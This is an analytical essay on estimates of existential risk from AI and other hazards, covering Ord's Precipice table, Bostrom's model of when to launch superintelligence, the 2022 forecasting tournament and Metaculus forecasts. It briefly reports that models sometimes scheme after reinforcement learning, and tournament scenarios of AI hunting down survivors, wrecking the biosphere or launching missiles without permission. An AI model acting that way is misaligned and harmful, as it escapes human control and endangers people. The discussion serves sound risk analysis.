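In chapter 6 of the book, Ord expects most pairs of risks to be positively correlated, because they have common causes and common solutions. A breakdown in international cooperation would make several risks worse, and better global institutions would reduce several. He doesn't estimate the correlations, but according to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of discussion notes, he recommends first assuming that the risks are independent, then checking what changes if they are fully correlated or fully anti-correlated. The table below applies that check to his figures, in percentage points.

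| Assumption | Total risk | Fall if AI risk disappears | Fall if engineered pandemics disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully anti-correlated (hazards never coincide) | 19.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| Independent | 17.8 | 9.1 | 2.8 |
| Fully correlated (smaller hazards nested in AI) | 10.0 | 6.7 | 0 |

Depending on how strongly the risks are correlated, AI's but-for contribution varies by a third, while the pandemic's can fall to zero. Positive correlation therefore tends to favour work on the largest risk, and its strength matters more to people who work on smaller ones. Ord suggests that if all risks were equally tractable, the world should divide its resources among them in proportion to their contributions to total risk. Under full correlation, that rule would give engineered pandemics no resources, which is a good reason to want evidence about the correlation before following the rule.

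Even when risks are independent, their sizes affect how much removing one of them lowers the total, a subject Ord discusses in Appendix D. If humanity faced only two independent hazards, with risks of 90% and 10%, the total risk would be 91%. Removing the smaller would lower it by one point, to 90%, while removing the larger would lower it by 81 points, to 10%. The larger risk is nine times as big but 81 times as valuable to remove, because escaping the smaller one is worth little to a civilisation that the larger one will probably destroy. Ord notes that this effect matters little when all the risks are close to zero. It is weak at the levels in his table, where the AI risk is 3 times the risk from engineered pandemics and about 3.2 times as valuable to remove.

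### Risk factors

The table has no row for war between great powers. Ord calls such a war a risk factor, meaning that it is unlikely to be an existential catastrophe itself but makes one more likely through other hazards. Other examples are economic stagnation, environmental collapse and a breakdown of the international order. Even the threat of such events could be harmful if it caused panic or discord. Peace, education and strong institutions can be "security factors", which make an existential catastrophe less likely.

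Ord estimated that a tenth of this century's existential risk would disappear if he knew that the great powers would stay at peace. He puts the total risk at 1 in 6, so a tenth of it is about 1.7 percentage points. That is roughly 17 times his estimate for nuclear war and more than his estimate for any named hazard in the table except AI and engineered pandemics. The risk from great-power war can't be added to the table's total because the rows already include it.

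That is a conditional estimate. Preventing war could have a smaller effect, because a century of peace would also be a sign of competent and cooperative governments.

*Beyond Simple Existential Risk* objects that research in this tradition treats the risks as nearly independent, and that *The Precipice* quantifies them by each hazard's separate contribution. This describes the table fairly but is less fair to the book, since chapter 6 discusses correlation and risk factors, though Ord never applies that discussion to the individual rows. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* asks whether anyone can reliably estimate the correlations, and finds little support in the chapter for the size of particular risk factors.

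### Disputes over the figures and Ord's revisions

Ord warns readers not to treat his numbers as completely objective or precise. He intends them to show the right order of magnitude, and writes that each could easily be three times higher or lower. His 10% estimate for AI could therefore be anywhere from about 3% to 30%. Even this range may be too narrow for events that have never happened. The AI estimate would be 100 times too high if the true risk were 0.1%, but it can be at most ten times too low, because no probability exceeds 100%.

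Ord's table can also influence later estimates. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* considered his figure for AI alongside two expert surveys and called it reasonable, and also convenient because he had estimated the other hazards too. The two estimates therefore shouldn't count as independent judgments. Readers who find several sources putting the risk from AI at "about 10%" would need to check how many were influenced by his estimate.

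Some readers have been surprised that the rows for unforeseen and other human-caused risks together contribute about 50 times as much risk as nuclear war. Many of the unknown dangers would come from technologies that nobody has built yet, so a 3% chance that they destroy humanity's future in a century need not mean that smaller versions, killing perhaps a tenth of humanity, should have happened already. Some may have no smaller version, since an AI able to kill a tenth of humanity might well be able to kill everyone.

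The sharpest numerical dispute is over nuclear war. Ord has explained that he assumed about half of its existential risk came from direct extinction and half from collapse, because he thought collapse was around ten times as likely but gave civilisation a 90% chance of recovering from it. His 1 in 1,000 estimate therefore implies about a 1 in 2,000 chance of extinction this century, or 5 in a million per year. One critic's estimate was more than 800,000 times lower. A figure that low requires extraordinary confidence that a model of nuclear war is complete. But Ord said in 2024 that scientists know of no way for an all-out war with current arsenals to cause extinction, so his number must mostly reflect the possibility of effects they have missed.

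In the same talk, Ord said that the risk from climate change had fallen since he wrote the book, partly because scientists had narrowed their estimates of how much warming a given amount of carbon causes. He said nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between the US and Russia was close to expiring, and funding for work on nuclear peace had collapsed. He described the changes in pandemic and AI risk as mixed. For AI, he thought that competition between companies was bad, government interest was good, and the shift from game-playing agents to language models had both advantages and drawbacks. He gave no new probabilities, because the old ones were heavily rounded and none had changed much.

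One of the advantages was that language models were not inherently agents pursuing their own goals. By November 2025, Ord was discussing models that do seek goals and sometimes scheme as a result of reinforcement learning, according to the summary of a podcast interview, *Toby Ord* (2025).

### How AI could lower the other rows

Ord's estimates for the other risks also depend on AI. He gives a 50% chance that AI more intelligent than humanity will arrive this century, so his figure for engineered pandemics should already reflect some of the protection that such AI could provide. As a rough illustration, suppose that such AI arrives at mid-century in half of all futures and that the other hazards pose no risk from then on. Humanity would then be exposed to those hazards for an average of three quarters of the century. Without AI, their combined risk would be about 11.6% instead of 8.7%, and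 AI's net contribution would be about 6 points instead of the but-for figure of 9.

Total risk also leaves out what humanity could gain. According to the EA Forum entry on the concept, Ord recognises that AI can bring humanity closer to fulfilling its potential while also adding to the risk of losing that potential.

Whether to hurry or delay AI depends on how each risk changes over time. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk, such as that of an asteroid impact, accumulates for as long as we remain in a vulnerable condition. A step risk, which Ord calls a transition risk, comes from passing through a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. Delay adds to state risks, but it can reduce a step risk if people use the time to prepare.

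*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* applies this framework to Ord's numbers. Its guess is that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point, reaching roughly zero after 50 years. The paper compares that gain with the state risks, using Ord's estimates for natural hazards, nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics. These add up to 0.32% per century, or about 0.003% per year, so a year's delay would reduce AI risk about 300 times as much as it increased the state risks. The paper concludes that humanity could delay for 1,000 years without accumulating much state risk. However, the total over that period would be about 3%, and on the paper's own assumptions the safety gains would end after 50 years.

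The remaining step risks (engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and other human-caused risks) total about 8% if they are independent, not far below Ord's 10% for AI. The paper suggests that hastening AI might reduce total risk if these other risks were larger than AI's or increasing. Whether it would do so depends on how much each total would change during the delay, so comparing their sizes is not enough.

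In the worst case for delay, all the other dangerous technologies arrive while humanity is waiting. Launching AI immediately carries a 50% risk but, if it succeeds, makes humanity safe from everything else. Launching after ten years lowers the AI risk to 40%, but humanity must first survive an 8% risk from the other technologies, for a total risk of about 45%. Delay is still safer, and it breaks even after about five years. If AI risk instead starts at Ord's 10% and takes the same 50 years to reach zero, each year of delay lowers it by only 0.2 percentage points. A delay that exposed humanity to all the other step risks would then have to last about 41 years to be worthwhile.

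Neither starting figure is well supported, and a steady decline is a guess. The classification is also uncertain. Pathogen engineering may begin as a step risk, but once many people have the tools, it becomes a state risk that continues every year. Delay might also make AI more dangerous if hardware kept improving, since more groups could then afford to build a superintelligence. The paper favors changing the order in which technologies arrive, by slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect people. Bostrom calls this differential technological development.

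### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. The condition is mainly ordinary ageing and disease, and he counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes they have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching at once gives them more expected years than never launching if

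(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the probability that AI kills everyone. The condition holds for any x below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the extra lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years, it would be 33%.

People can also wait for AI to become safer. In Bostrom's basic timing model, AI risk falls by a constant proportion each year while people continue to die at a rate of 2.5% per year. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would no longer save more expected life than would be lost to ordinary deaths. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) had earlier studied the same trade-off for humanity's survival, with existential state risk in place of ordinary deaths. It found that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could easily be rational.

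The best date to launch AI depends heavily on whether the harm of waiting is measured in ordinary deaths or in existential risk. The table below shows the best date if AI risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The first row uses Bostrom's formula. In the other two, the date is chosen only to maximise humanity's chance of survival, using Ord's figures for the risk of waiting and assuming that a successful AI removes the other risks.

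| Cost of waiting | Yearly rate | Best delay | AI risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deaths among people alive today | 2.5% | 9 years | 19% |
| All of Ord's other rows, spread evenly over the century | 0.09% | 39 years | 0.9% |
| Only the state risks in Ord's table | 0.003% | 70 years | 0.03% |

With the same beliefs about AI, one planner would launch at a 19% risk of extinction and another would wait until the risk was below 1%. They differ mostly over whose lives count, since the first gives no weight to the future generations who would never be born. Bostrom acknowledges this limit in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he says he originally planned to include an analysis that minimises existential risk but set it aside for future work that he might never do.

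The best launch date also depends on other assumptions. If people care less about distant years, later launches look better, unless life after superintelligence would also be much more enjoyable. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after researchers have a system they can test, so he often favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong, including secret development and a ban that never ends, and says that the models alone don't support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

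Bostrom also thinks that if death rates change suddenly just before superintelligence arrives, they are more likely to rise than fall. Systems slightly short of superintelligence could spread the ability to make bioweapons or raise the stakes between states enough to start a major war, while medical benefits would have to wait for clinical trials. AI could therefore raise Ord's figures for pandemics and war before it could lower them. In the calculation above, doubling ordinary mortality would cut the best delay from nine years to about four, and planners who cared only about people alive today would accept a 32% risk of extinction at launch.

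## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Ord's table gives one person's judgment, and its rows add up to slightly more than its total, as they should if some hazards can coincide. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to a large group that included superforecasters. The superforecasters' median probabilities of extinction from the named hazards add up to less than half their median probability of extinction from any cause. Anyone who uses these forecasts to estimate AI's share of the risk has to decide how to interpret the difference.

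The institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI and the others on biological risks, nuclear weapons, climate or existential risk in general. Forecasts closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and before most people had tried a capable chatbot.

### How the tournament worked

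*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their answers after discussion. Next, the institute merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for a second round of debate. Finally, participants saw the forecasts and discussions of other groups and could revise once more. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, which had 59 questions.

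The institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and for written arguments that persuaded other participants and improved their forecasts. It hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would produce a shared estimate. But Karger and colleagues reported in 2025 that neither group had materially changed the other's views after four months. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence impartially, but less so if participants were looking to confirm their existing views and events were unlikely to prove them wrong.

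Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whom *the extinction tournament* quotes at length, gives more mundane reasons. He thought the organisers spread the debate too thinly by encouraging people to work on many questions instead of a few central disagreements. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was another round of hype, and he struggled to find evidence that would change their minds. He also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports an even wider gap, 20% against 0.12%, in a later exercise with people chosen because they disagreed about AI.

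The experts were also not a representative sample of their fields. Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, says the institute recruited partly through organisations working on existential risk and a post on the EA Forum. She expects the tournament's biological experts to be more worried about extinction than people at an ordinary health security conference. The same is probably true of the AI experts. The difference between experts and superforecasters is therefore a poor measure of how expertise affects a forecast, since some experts took part partly out of concern about extinction.

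### Rewarding forecasts about 2100

Ordinary forecasting contests pay people once the answer is known. Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that this works poorly for existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and good short-run proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Nobody could collect a prize after extinction, and survival would be only weak evidence about who was right. Suppose someone thinks the true chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 is equally likely to be 0.38% or 3%, the median forecasts of the superforecasters and the AI experts. If humanity is still alive in 2100, her confidence in the lower figure should rise from 50% to only 50.7%.

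For questions about dates after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and the score depended on those predictions. A participant could put the chance of AI-caused extinction at 10% without lowering her score, but to score well she had to predict that superforecasters would typically answer around 0.4% and AI experts around 3%.

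The method assumes that careful, well-informed people tend to reach answers close to what the evidence supports, so studying the evidence is a good way to predict their answers. This works best if participants have no other way to predict them. In the tournament, participants spent months reading each other's forecasts, and someone who remembered those forecasts well could have earned a high score without forming any view about AI.

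Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that people with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of extinction risk. The median estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts. There is some evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions. If that also holds for forecasts about 2100, the lower figures deserve more weight.

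The evidence for that is thin. Only five AI experts were in the top fifth. Superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar suggests that this may only be because they belong to a small community that often discusses forecasts together. Karger and colleagues found that people who were especially worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was, which would lower their reciprocal scores even if they were right about AI. Short-range accuracy doesn't settle the matter either, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well.

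Clancy calls the tournament's forecasts of biological catastrophe the gold standard and puts the burden of proof on anyone who would replace them. The forecasts probably reflect more work and argument than most survey answers. But the debate and prizes could improve the forecasts only if they influenced the participants, and the two groups' forecasts on AI still differed by about a factor of eight at the end.

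### The forecasts for 2100

The table shows the superforecasters' medians. A catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population below 5,000. The non-anthropogenic row covers natural events such as asteroid impacts, but not pathogens. The last column is the extinction figure divided by the catastrophe figure.

| Hazard | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
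|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Non-anthropogenic | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| *Sum of the rows* | 7.98% | 0.47% | 6% |
| *Any cause, asked separately* | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |
| *Difference* | 1.07 points | 0.53 points | 50% |

Nuclear weapons are the largest source of catastrophe risk in the table, but AI is the largest source of extinction risk by a factor of five. According to the teams' summaries of their discussions, the main argument against extinction from any source was that the last survivors would be so hard to reach. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes, who need nothing from the rest of civilisation. A nuclear war or a pandemic cannot search for them, but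 an AI system could. It could also make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect, for example by lowering oxygen levels to stop metal from corroding. Sceptics replied that an AI system would have little reason to bother, since such people would be no threat to it.

The AI experts gave a 12% probability to a catastrophe caused by AI and 3% to extinction. Experts on each of the other hazards were also more pessimistic than the superforecasters. The biological experts' median for extinction from pathogens was 1.01%, about 85 times the superforecasters' 0.012%, although only seven of them answered the final survey. The experts and superforecasters agreed more about how to allocate resources. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the hazards, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear risk first only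 in the survey after the tournament, and only when dividing $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of the hazards.

### What counted as caused by AI

As Hadshar reports the question, the organisers asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or reduce the population below the 5,000 threshold by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100. They also supplied resolution details, but the question itself doesn't specify whether AI must be the main cause or only one of several, or whether a catastrophe counts if a person gave the order.

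The teams' summaries show that some participants interpreted AI risk broadly. Several of the AI catastrophes they discussed involved other hazards, such as a pathogen that an AI system develops or releases, or a nuclear war that results from using AI in military planning. One team described a military computer virus that learns to launch missiles and does so without permission. Another explicitly included the use of limited AI systems in areas that are already dangerous, such as war, nuclear material and pathogens. A participant who agreed with that team would have counted an AI-assisted pandemic as AI risk even if a human terrorist was in charge.

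Such a pandemic could also count in the pathogen row. In the tournament's question about smaller pandemics, which Clancy quotes, the organisers asked whether a genetically engineered pathogen would be "the cause of death" for more than 1% of humanity. That wording specifies what killed people but not who made the pathogen. If participants understood the extinction question in the same way, a pandemic that AI made possible belonged in both rows. A nuclear war that an AI system started would also be both a nuclear catastrophe and one that AI caused. A war between states racing to build AI, in which people made every decision, would clearly belong in the nuclear row, but whether it also belonged in the AI row would depend on how far back the forecaster traced its causes.

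Williams noticed a related problem in the more detailed questions about pathogens. The biological experts gave a much higher overall risk than the superforecasters, but the two groups gave similar answers about specific sources, namely laboratory leaks and the use of bioweapons by states and by non-state actors. This may be because the experts were thinking of an AI system that releases a pathogen by itself. The tournament defined a non-state actor as an individual, group or organisation, so it was unclear whether an AI system qualified. The overall question would have covered such an attack, but perhaps none of the questions about specific sources did.

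In *Conditional Trees*, from a later project at the institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked about the population falling below 5,000 with AI as "a proximate cause". The word "a" allows for other causes, so a nuclear war launched by AI would qualify, while "proximate" would probably exclude a war that people fought over AI. Participants in 2022 may not have applied the same rule, so their AI figure is best understood as covering loss of control to AI and an unknown portion of the disasters that AI causes through something else, such as nuclear war.

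### Why the parts fall short of the total

Overlap between hazards makes the parts add up to more than the total, as in Ord's table, so it can't explain why the superforecasters' total is larger than the sum of its parts. If a single consistent forecaster held exactly the superforecasters' medians, at least 0.53 percentage points of extinction risk would have to come from something other than the hazards listed.

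Unlisted causes are the obvious explanation for the gap between the superforecasters' total risk and the sum of their listed risks, but they would have to be unusually lethal to fill it. The list leaves out climate change, nanotechnology, dangerous experiments and technologies that nobody has thought of. Ord attributed more than a quarter of his summed risk to causes of this sort. The superforecasters' gap is 1.07 percentage points for catastrophe and 0.53 for extinction, so about half of the catastrophes from unlisted causes would have to end in extinction. Their forecasts imply a proportion of under a fifth for AI, even though AI can hunt for survivors. The proportion for unlisted causes falls if the listed hazards overlap, because more of the catastrophe total is left for unlisted causes, but it is still 38% if the hazards are independent.

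The forecasts for 2050 make the explanation harder to accept. Superforecasters gave AI a 0.03% chance of causing extinction by then, nuclear weapons 0.01% and non-anthropogenic hazards 0.0014%, but put the total risk at 0.3%. Even if all the pathogen risk for the century came before 2050, the listed risks would add up to less than a fifth of the total. Unlisted causes would then have to be about eight times as dangerous as AI until 2050, but only 1.4 times as dangerous over the whole century. One would expect the risk from technologies that don't exist yet to grow relative to the risk from AI over that time.

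Combinations of hazards could account for some of the gap. For example, a nuclear war might kill most people, a pandemic might follow, and the few survivors might be unable to feed themselves. If no single hazard would have been enough to cause extinction, a forecaster who considered each one separately might leave this scenario out of the estimates for individual hazards and include it only in the estimate for extinction from any cause. This would also help explain why the gap is 53% of the total for extinction but only 12% for catastrophe, since one hazard can kill a tenth of humanity, but killing the last few thousand people might take several. Still, it would be a bold claim that half of all extinctions would happen this way, and the published medians don't show whether any forecaster believed it.

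Another explanation is that the median total doesn't have to equal the sum of the medians for each hazard. Imagine three forecasters, one worried about AI, one about nuclear war and one about pathogens. Each gives 1% to the hazard they fear and 0.01% to each of the other two. Each forecaster's total is 1.02%, but the median for each hazard is 0.01%, so the medians add up to 0.03%. A gap of this kind can appear even if each forecaster's numbers are consistent and nobody believes in unlisted causes.

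Unlike medians, the means for separate hazards must add up to the mean total risk if each person's estimates add up to their own total, even when people disagree about which hazard is most dangerous. The tournament's individual forecasts, with superforecasters and experts pooled, imply a median extinction risk of 0.029% per year. The medians for AI, nuclear weapons and non-anthropogenic hazards add up to 0.014%, about half of that, which leaves a gap similar to the superforecasters'. The mean risk is 0.165% per year, and the means for the same three hazards add up to 0.149%, about 90% of it, even without pathogens. On this evidence, much of the gap probably comes from how medians combine.

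A few very worried people dominate the means, so that test shows that the numbers roughly add up for them but is weaker evidence about a typical superforecaster. The example of the three forecasters also may not describe the tournament well. People who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for other hazards, and if everyone ranked in the same order on every hazard, the medians would add up exactly. A better test would subtract the sum of each superforecaster's estimates for individual hazards from that person's own total, then look at the typical difference.

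Differences in who answered matter less for superforecasters than for experts. Nearly all the superforecasters answered the AI question, and most answered the pathogen question, but the expert figures for each hazard come from different people. AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI at 3%, biological experts put it at 1.01% for pathogens, and nuclear experts put it at 0.55% for nuclear weapons. These add up to about 4.6%, while experts as a whole gave about 6% for extinction from any cause. Because these figures don't represent any one person's beliefs, the difference of 1.4 points can't be read as anyone's estimate of the risk from other causes.

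The pathogen forecasts also came from a separate survey. The institute's funders feared that debating how a pathogen could kill everyone might produce dangerous information, so participants answered those questions before and after the tournament, without discussion or written reasons. The superforecasters might have given higher figures after hearing the experts' case, but their estimate would have had to be about 46 times as high to close the gap, and months of debate about AI changed their views very little.

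The organisers also asked for the total directly instead of calculating it from the parts. Participants may simply have chosen a small round number. Few people have practice in telling 0.5% from 1% on a question like this, and in the institute's experiments with the public, even asking for odds instead of percentages changed the answers enormously.

AI's share of extinction risk depends heavily on the denominator. If the superforecasters' 1% forecast for total extinction risk is right, AI would be enough to cause extinction in 38% of the futures where extinction happens. If the separately forecast hazards cover all the risk and never coincide, the figure is 81%. The same calculation for catastrophe gives 24% or 27%. The tournament therefore supports a fairly stable estimate of AI's share of catastrophes, as superforecasters saw it in 2022, but only a very loose one for extinction.

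### Forecasts that assume AGI

A low estimate of AI risk can mean that someone expects powerful AI to be safe, or that they expect it to arrive too late to matter. To separate the two, the institute asked participants after the tournament to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, defining it as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or that transforms society just as deeply. It also asked about transformative AI, which it defined as AI that causes world output in some year to exceed its previous peak by more than 15%. Hadshar compares these answers with the same people's tournament answers.

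| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused extinction by 2100, nothing assumed | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

The figures in the first row are lower than the 0.38% and 3% in the main results because only some participants answered the follow-up, and they had been less worried than the rest. *The extinction tournament* quotes the institute's comparison of 0.38% with 1%, which makes the increase look smaller than it was because the first figure covers all the superforecasters and the second only those who answered the follow-up. Among participants who answered both times, the superforecasters' figure rose by a factor of 4.4 and the AI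 experts' figure tripled.

But in the tournament, the organisers had asked whether AI would cause extinction. In the follow-up they asked for "the probability of human extinction" and named no cause, although Hadshar's table labels the answers as AI extinction risk. They also dropped the 5,000-person threshold. A participant who took the new wording literally would have included nuclear war, pathogens and every other cause, and should have compared the answer with total risk. The superforecasters' total in the tournament was 1%, the same as their answer assuming AGI. The experts' total was about 6%, also matching the AI experts' answer. Read literally, the answers might therefore imply that the arrival of AGI makes no difference to the chance of extinction.

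Few participants can have meant that. They had just spent months on a tournament with separate questions for each hazard, and many would have assumed that a question about AGI concerned the danger from AI. The match between the totals is also rough, since the people who answered the follow-up were less worried and may have had a total below 1%. But some participants probably estimated the risk from AI and others the risk from all causes, and the medians don't show how many did each. If the superforecasters included other causes, and if those causes make up the 0.62 points of their total that remain after subtracting AI's 0.38, only about 0.4 points of the 1% would be left for AI. The estimate for AI would then have less than doubled from 0.225%.

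On the narrow reading, the follow-up measures how dangerous people thought AGI would be, while on the literal reading it also includes any protection AGI would provide against other hazards. Comparing the literal forecast with the chance of extinction if AGI does not arrive would give a first indication of AI's net contribution, but Hadshar reports no forecast for that case. Even with one, the difference would also reflect whatever else distinguishes futures with AGI from futures without it. Asking everyone for both the chance of extinction from any cause and the chance of extinction caused by AI, with AGI and without, would have removed most of the ambiguity.

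The narrow reading fits the superforecasters' other answers. Their median chance of AGI by 2070 was 13%. Multiplying this by a 1% chance of extinction gives 0.13%, a little over half of their 0.225% estimate. The rest could come from AGI that arrives after 2070 or from less capable systems. On these numbers, their estimate was low largely because they doubted that AGI would arrive by 2070. But they were still far less worried than the AI experts when both groups assumed AGI, so timing explains only part of the disagreement.

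Events after October 2022 mainly affect estimates of when AGI will arrive. *The extinction tournament* notes that the leaked cost of training GPT-4, $63 million, was well above the superforecasters' median forecast of $35 million for the most expensive training run by 2024. When the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, most kept their forecasts. For a reader who now considers AGI by 2070 very likely, the conditional 1% is a better starting point than the 0.38%. On either reading of the follow-up, 1% is the most the median superforecaster could have assigned to AI-caused extinction, apart from cases where a few thousand people survive. It may still be too low if AGI arrives early, because people who gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070 were probably imagining it near the end of that period, with about 30 years left before 2100, whereas AGI in 2030 would leave 70.

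## Asking what share of catastrophes AI would cause: Metaculus and the LEAP panel

The 2022 tournament's forecasts are consistent with an AI share of anywhere from 38% to 81% of extinction risk, because participants estimated the total separately from its parts. Forecasters can avoid this ambiguity by estimating the total first and then dividing it. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, users estimate the chance of a global catastrophe and then the chance that AI would be the cause if one happened. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked specialists in 2026 for both the risk from AI and the total, under slow and rapid AI progress.

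### Multiplying the Metaculus forecasts

A user called Tamay began the "Ragnarök" series on Metaculus in October 2018. Its opening question, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018), covers a fall of that size from any cause within any five-year period. In other questions, forecasters assume that such a catastrophe has happened and estimate the probability that AI, nuclear war or another hazard caused it. In a further set, they assume a catastrophe from one particular hazard and estimate the probability that it would kill 95% of humanity or more. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, an EA Forum post by the series' designer, calls this "(near) extinction" and allows 25 years for the population to fall that far.

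Metaculus users put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 35% in late 2025. By mid-2026, they gave a 25% chance that AI would be the cause if one occurred, and a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe would become a near-extinction. The chance that AI causes a near-extinction is therefore

35% × 25% × 30% = 2.6%.

Leaving out the last factor gives a probability of 8.75% for an AI catastrophe of any size above the threshold. The table shows the same calculation with older forecasts from Tamay's question pages in October 2024, the LessWrong post *Probability of AI-caused disaster* in early 2025, and Metaculus in August 2025.

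| Date of forecasts | Catastrophe from any cause | AI is the cause, given a catastrophe | Near-extinction, given an AI catastrophe | AI catastrophe | AI near-extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 30% | 37% | 68% | 11.1% | 7.5% |
| Early 2025 | 33% | 40% | 50% | 13.2% | 6.6% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 25% | 22% | 8.75% | 1.9% |
| Mid-2026 | 35% (late 2025) | 25% | 30% | 8.75% | 2.6% |

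The estimate for near-extinction fell by about three quarters between October 2024 and August 2025. It's hard to think of anything in those ten months that would have made AI so much less dangerous. New forecasters may have moved the figure instead, since the number of people who had answered the near-extinction question rose from 226, when the forecast was 68%, to 329, when it was 30%. The 2.6% estimate will probably be quite different in a year.

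The forecasters also disagree widely. In August 2025, the range shown beside the 35% was 10% to 60%, and the range beside AI's 25% share was 10% to 50%. Multiplying group forecasts gives too low an average when the people who most expect a catastrophe are also the ones who most expect AI to cause it. Suppose one forecaster gives 60% for a catastrophe and 50% for AI as its cause, while another gives 10% for each. Their estimates for an AI catastrophe are 30% and 1%, which average 15.5%. Averaging their answers to each question first and then multiplying gives 35% × 30%, or 10.5%. The published figures are not enough to check whether the forecasts are related in this way, and the questions have different forecasters.

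The method of combining forecasts matters even more. Alongside its ordinary community forecasts, Metaculus produces forecasts that give more weight to users with good track records. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* reports that the Ragnarök series at one point implied a 12.16% chance of near-extinction from all hazards using the community forecasts, and 3.66% using the weighted ones. In the weighted figures for September 2023, AI accounted for 3.39 of those 3.66 points. As in the tournament, people with better records on short-range questions were less worried, though their accuracy may not carry over to questions about 2100.

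AI's lead over other hazards comes mostly from how deadly forecasters expect an AI catastrophe to be. In mid-2025, Metaculus users gave nuclear war a 22% chance of being the cause if a catastrophe occurs, close to AI's 25%, but gave a nuclear catastrophe only a 5% chance of killing 95% of humanity. Combined with the chance that any catastrophe occurs, these figures put the probability of nuclear war killing 95% of humanity at about 0.4%, a fifth of AI's 1.9%. The 2022 superforecasters also rated extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war.

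In the tournament, unlisted causes could explain the gap between the forecasts for individual causes and the forecast for the total only if roughly 40% or 50% of the catastrophes they caused ended in extinction. The Metaculus series includes a question about "other" risks. In August 2025, users gave catastrophes from these risks a 24% chance of becoming near-extinctions, slightly above the 22% for AI. They apparently considered unlisted hazards unusually lethal, but not lethal enough to close the tournament's gap, particularly since a near-extinction can leave 400 million people alive.

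### One principal cause

Under the Ragnarök question, a catastrophe counts as AI-caused if it results "principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)", as quoted in *Probability of AI-caused disaster*. If a terrorist kills a billion people with a pathogen that an AI system helped design, a judge has to decide whether AI or bioengineering was the principal cause. Only one can be the principal cause, so the shares for a single catastrophe never add up to more than 100%.

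The drawback of this rule is that it leaves out contributing causes. If the judge always named the pathogen as the cause, AI's share of such pandemics would be zero even if none of them could have happened without AI. A share calculated this way can therefore be far below AI's but-for contribution.

The rule is also unclear about whether deliberate misuse counts. The question's title refers to "an artificial intelligence failure-mode", which suggests a malfunction, whereas "deployment" could include an army using AI exactly as intended. Questions about smaller disasters are more explicit. Some on Metaculus require an AI system to behave unexpectedly and exclude harm that a person ordered. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, one question about a disaster with a million deaths or $100 billion in damage includes misuse and military use. The market's probability of such a disaster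 before 2030 was 32%.

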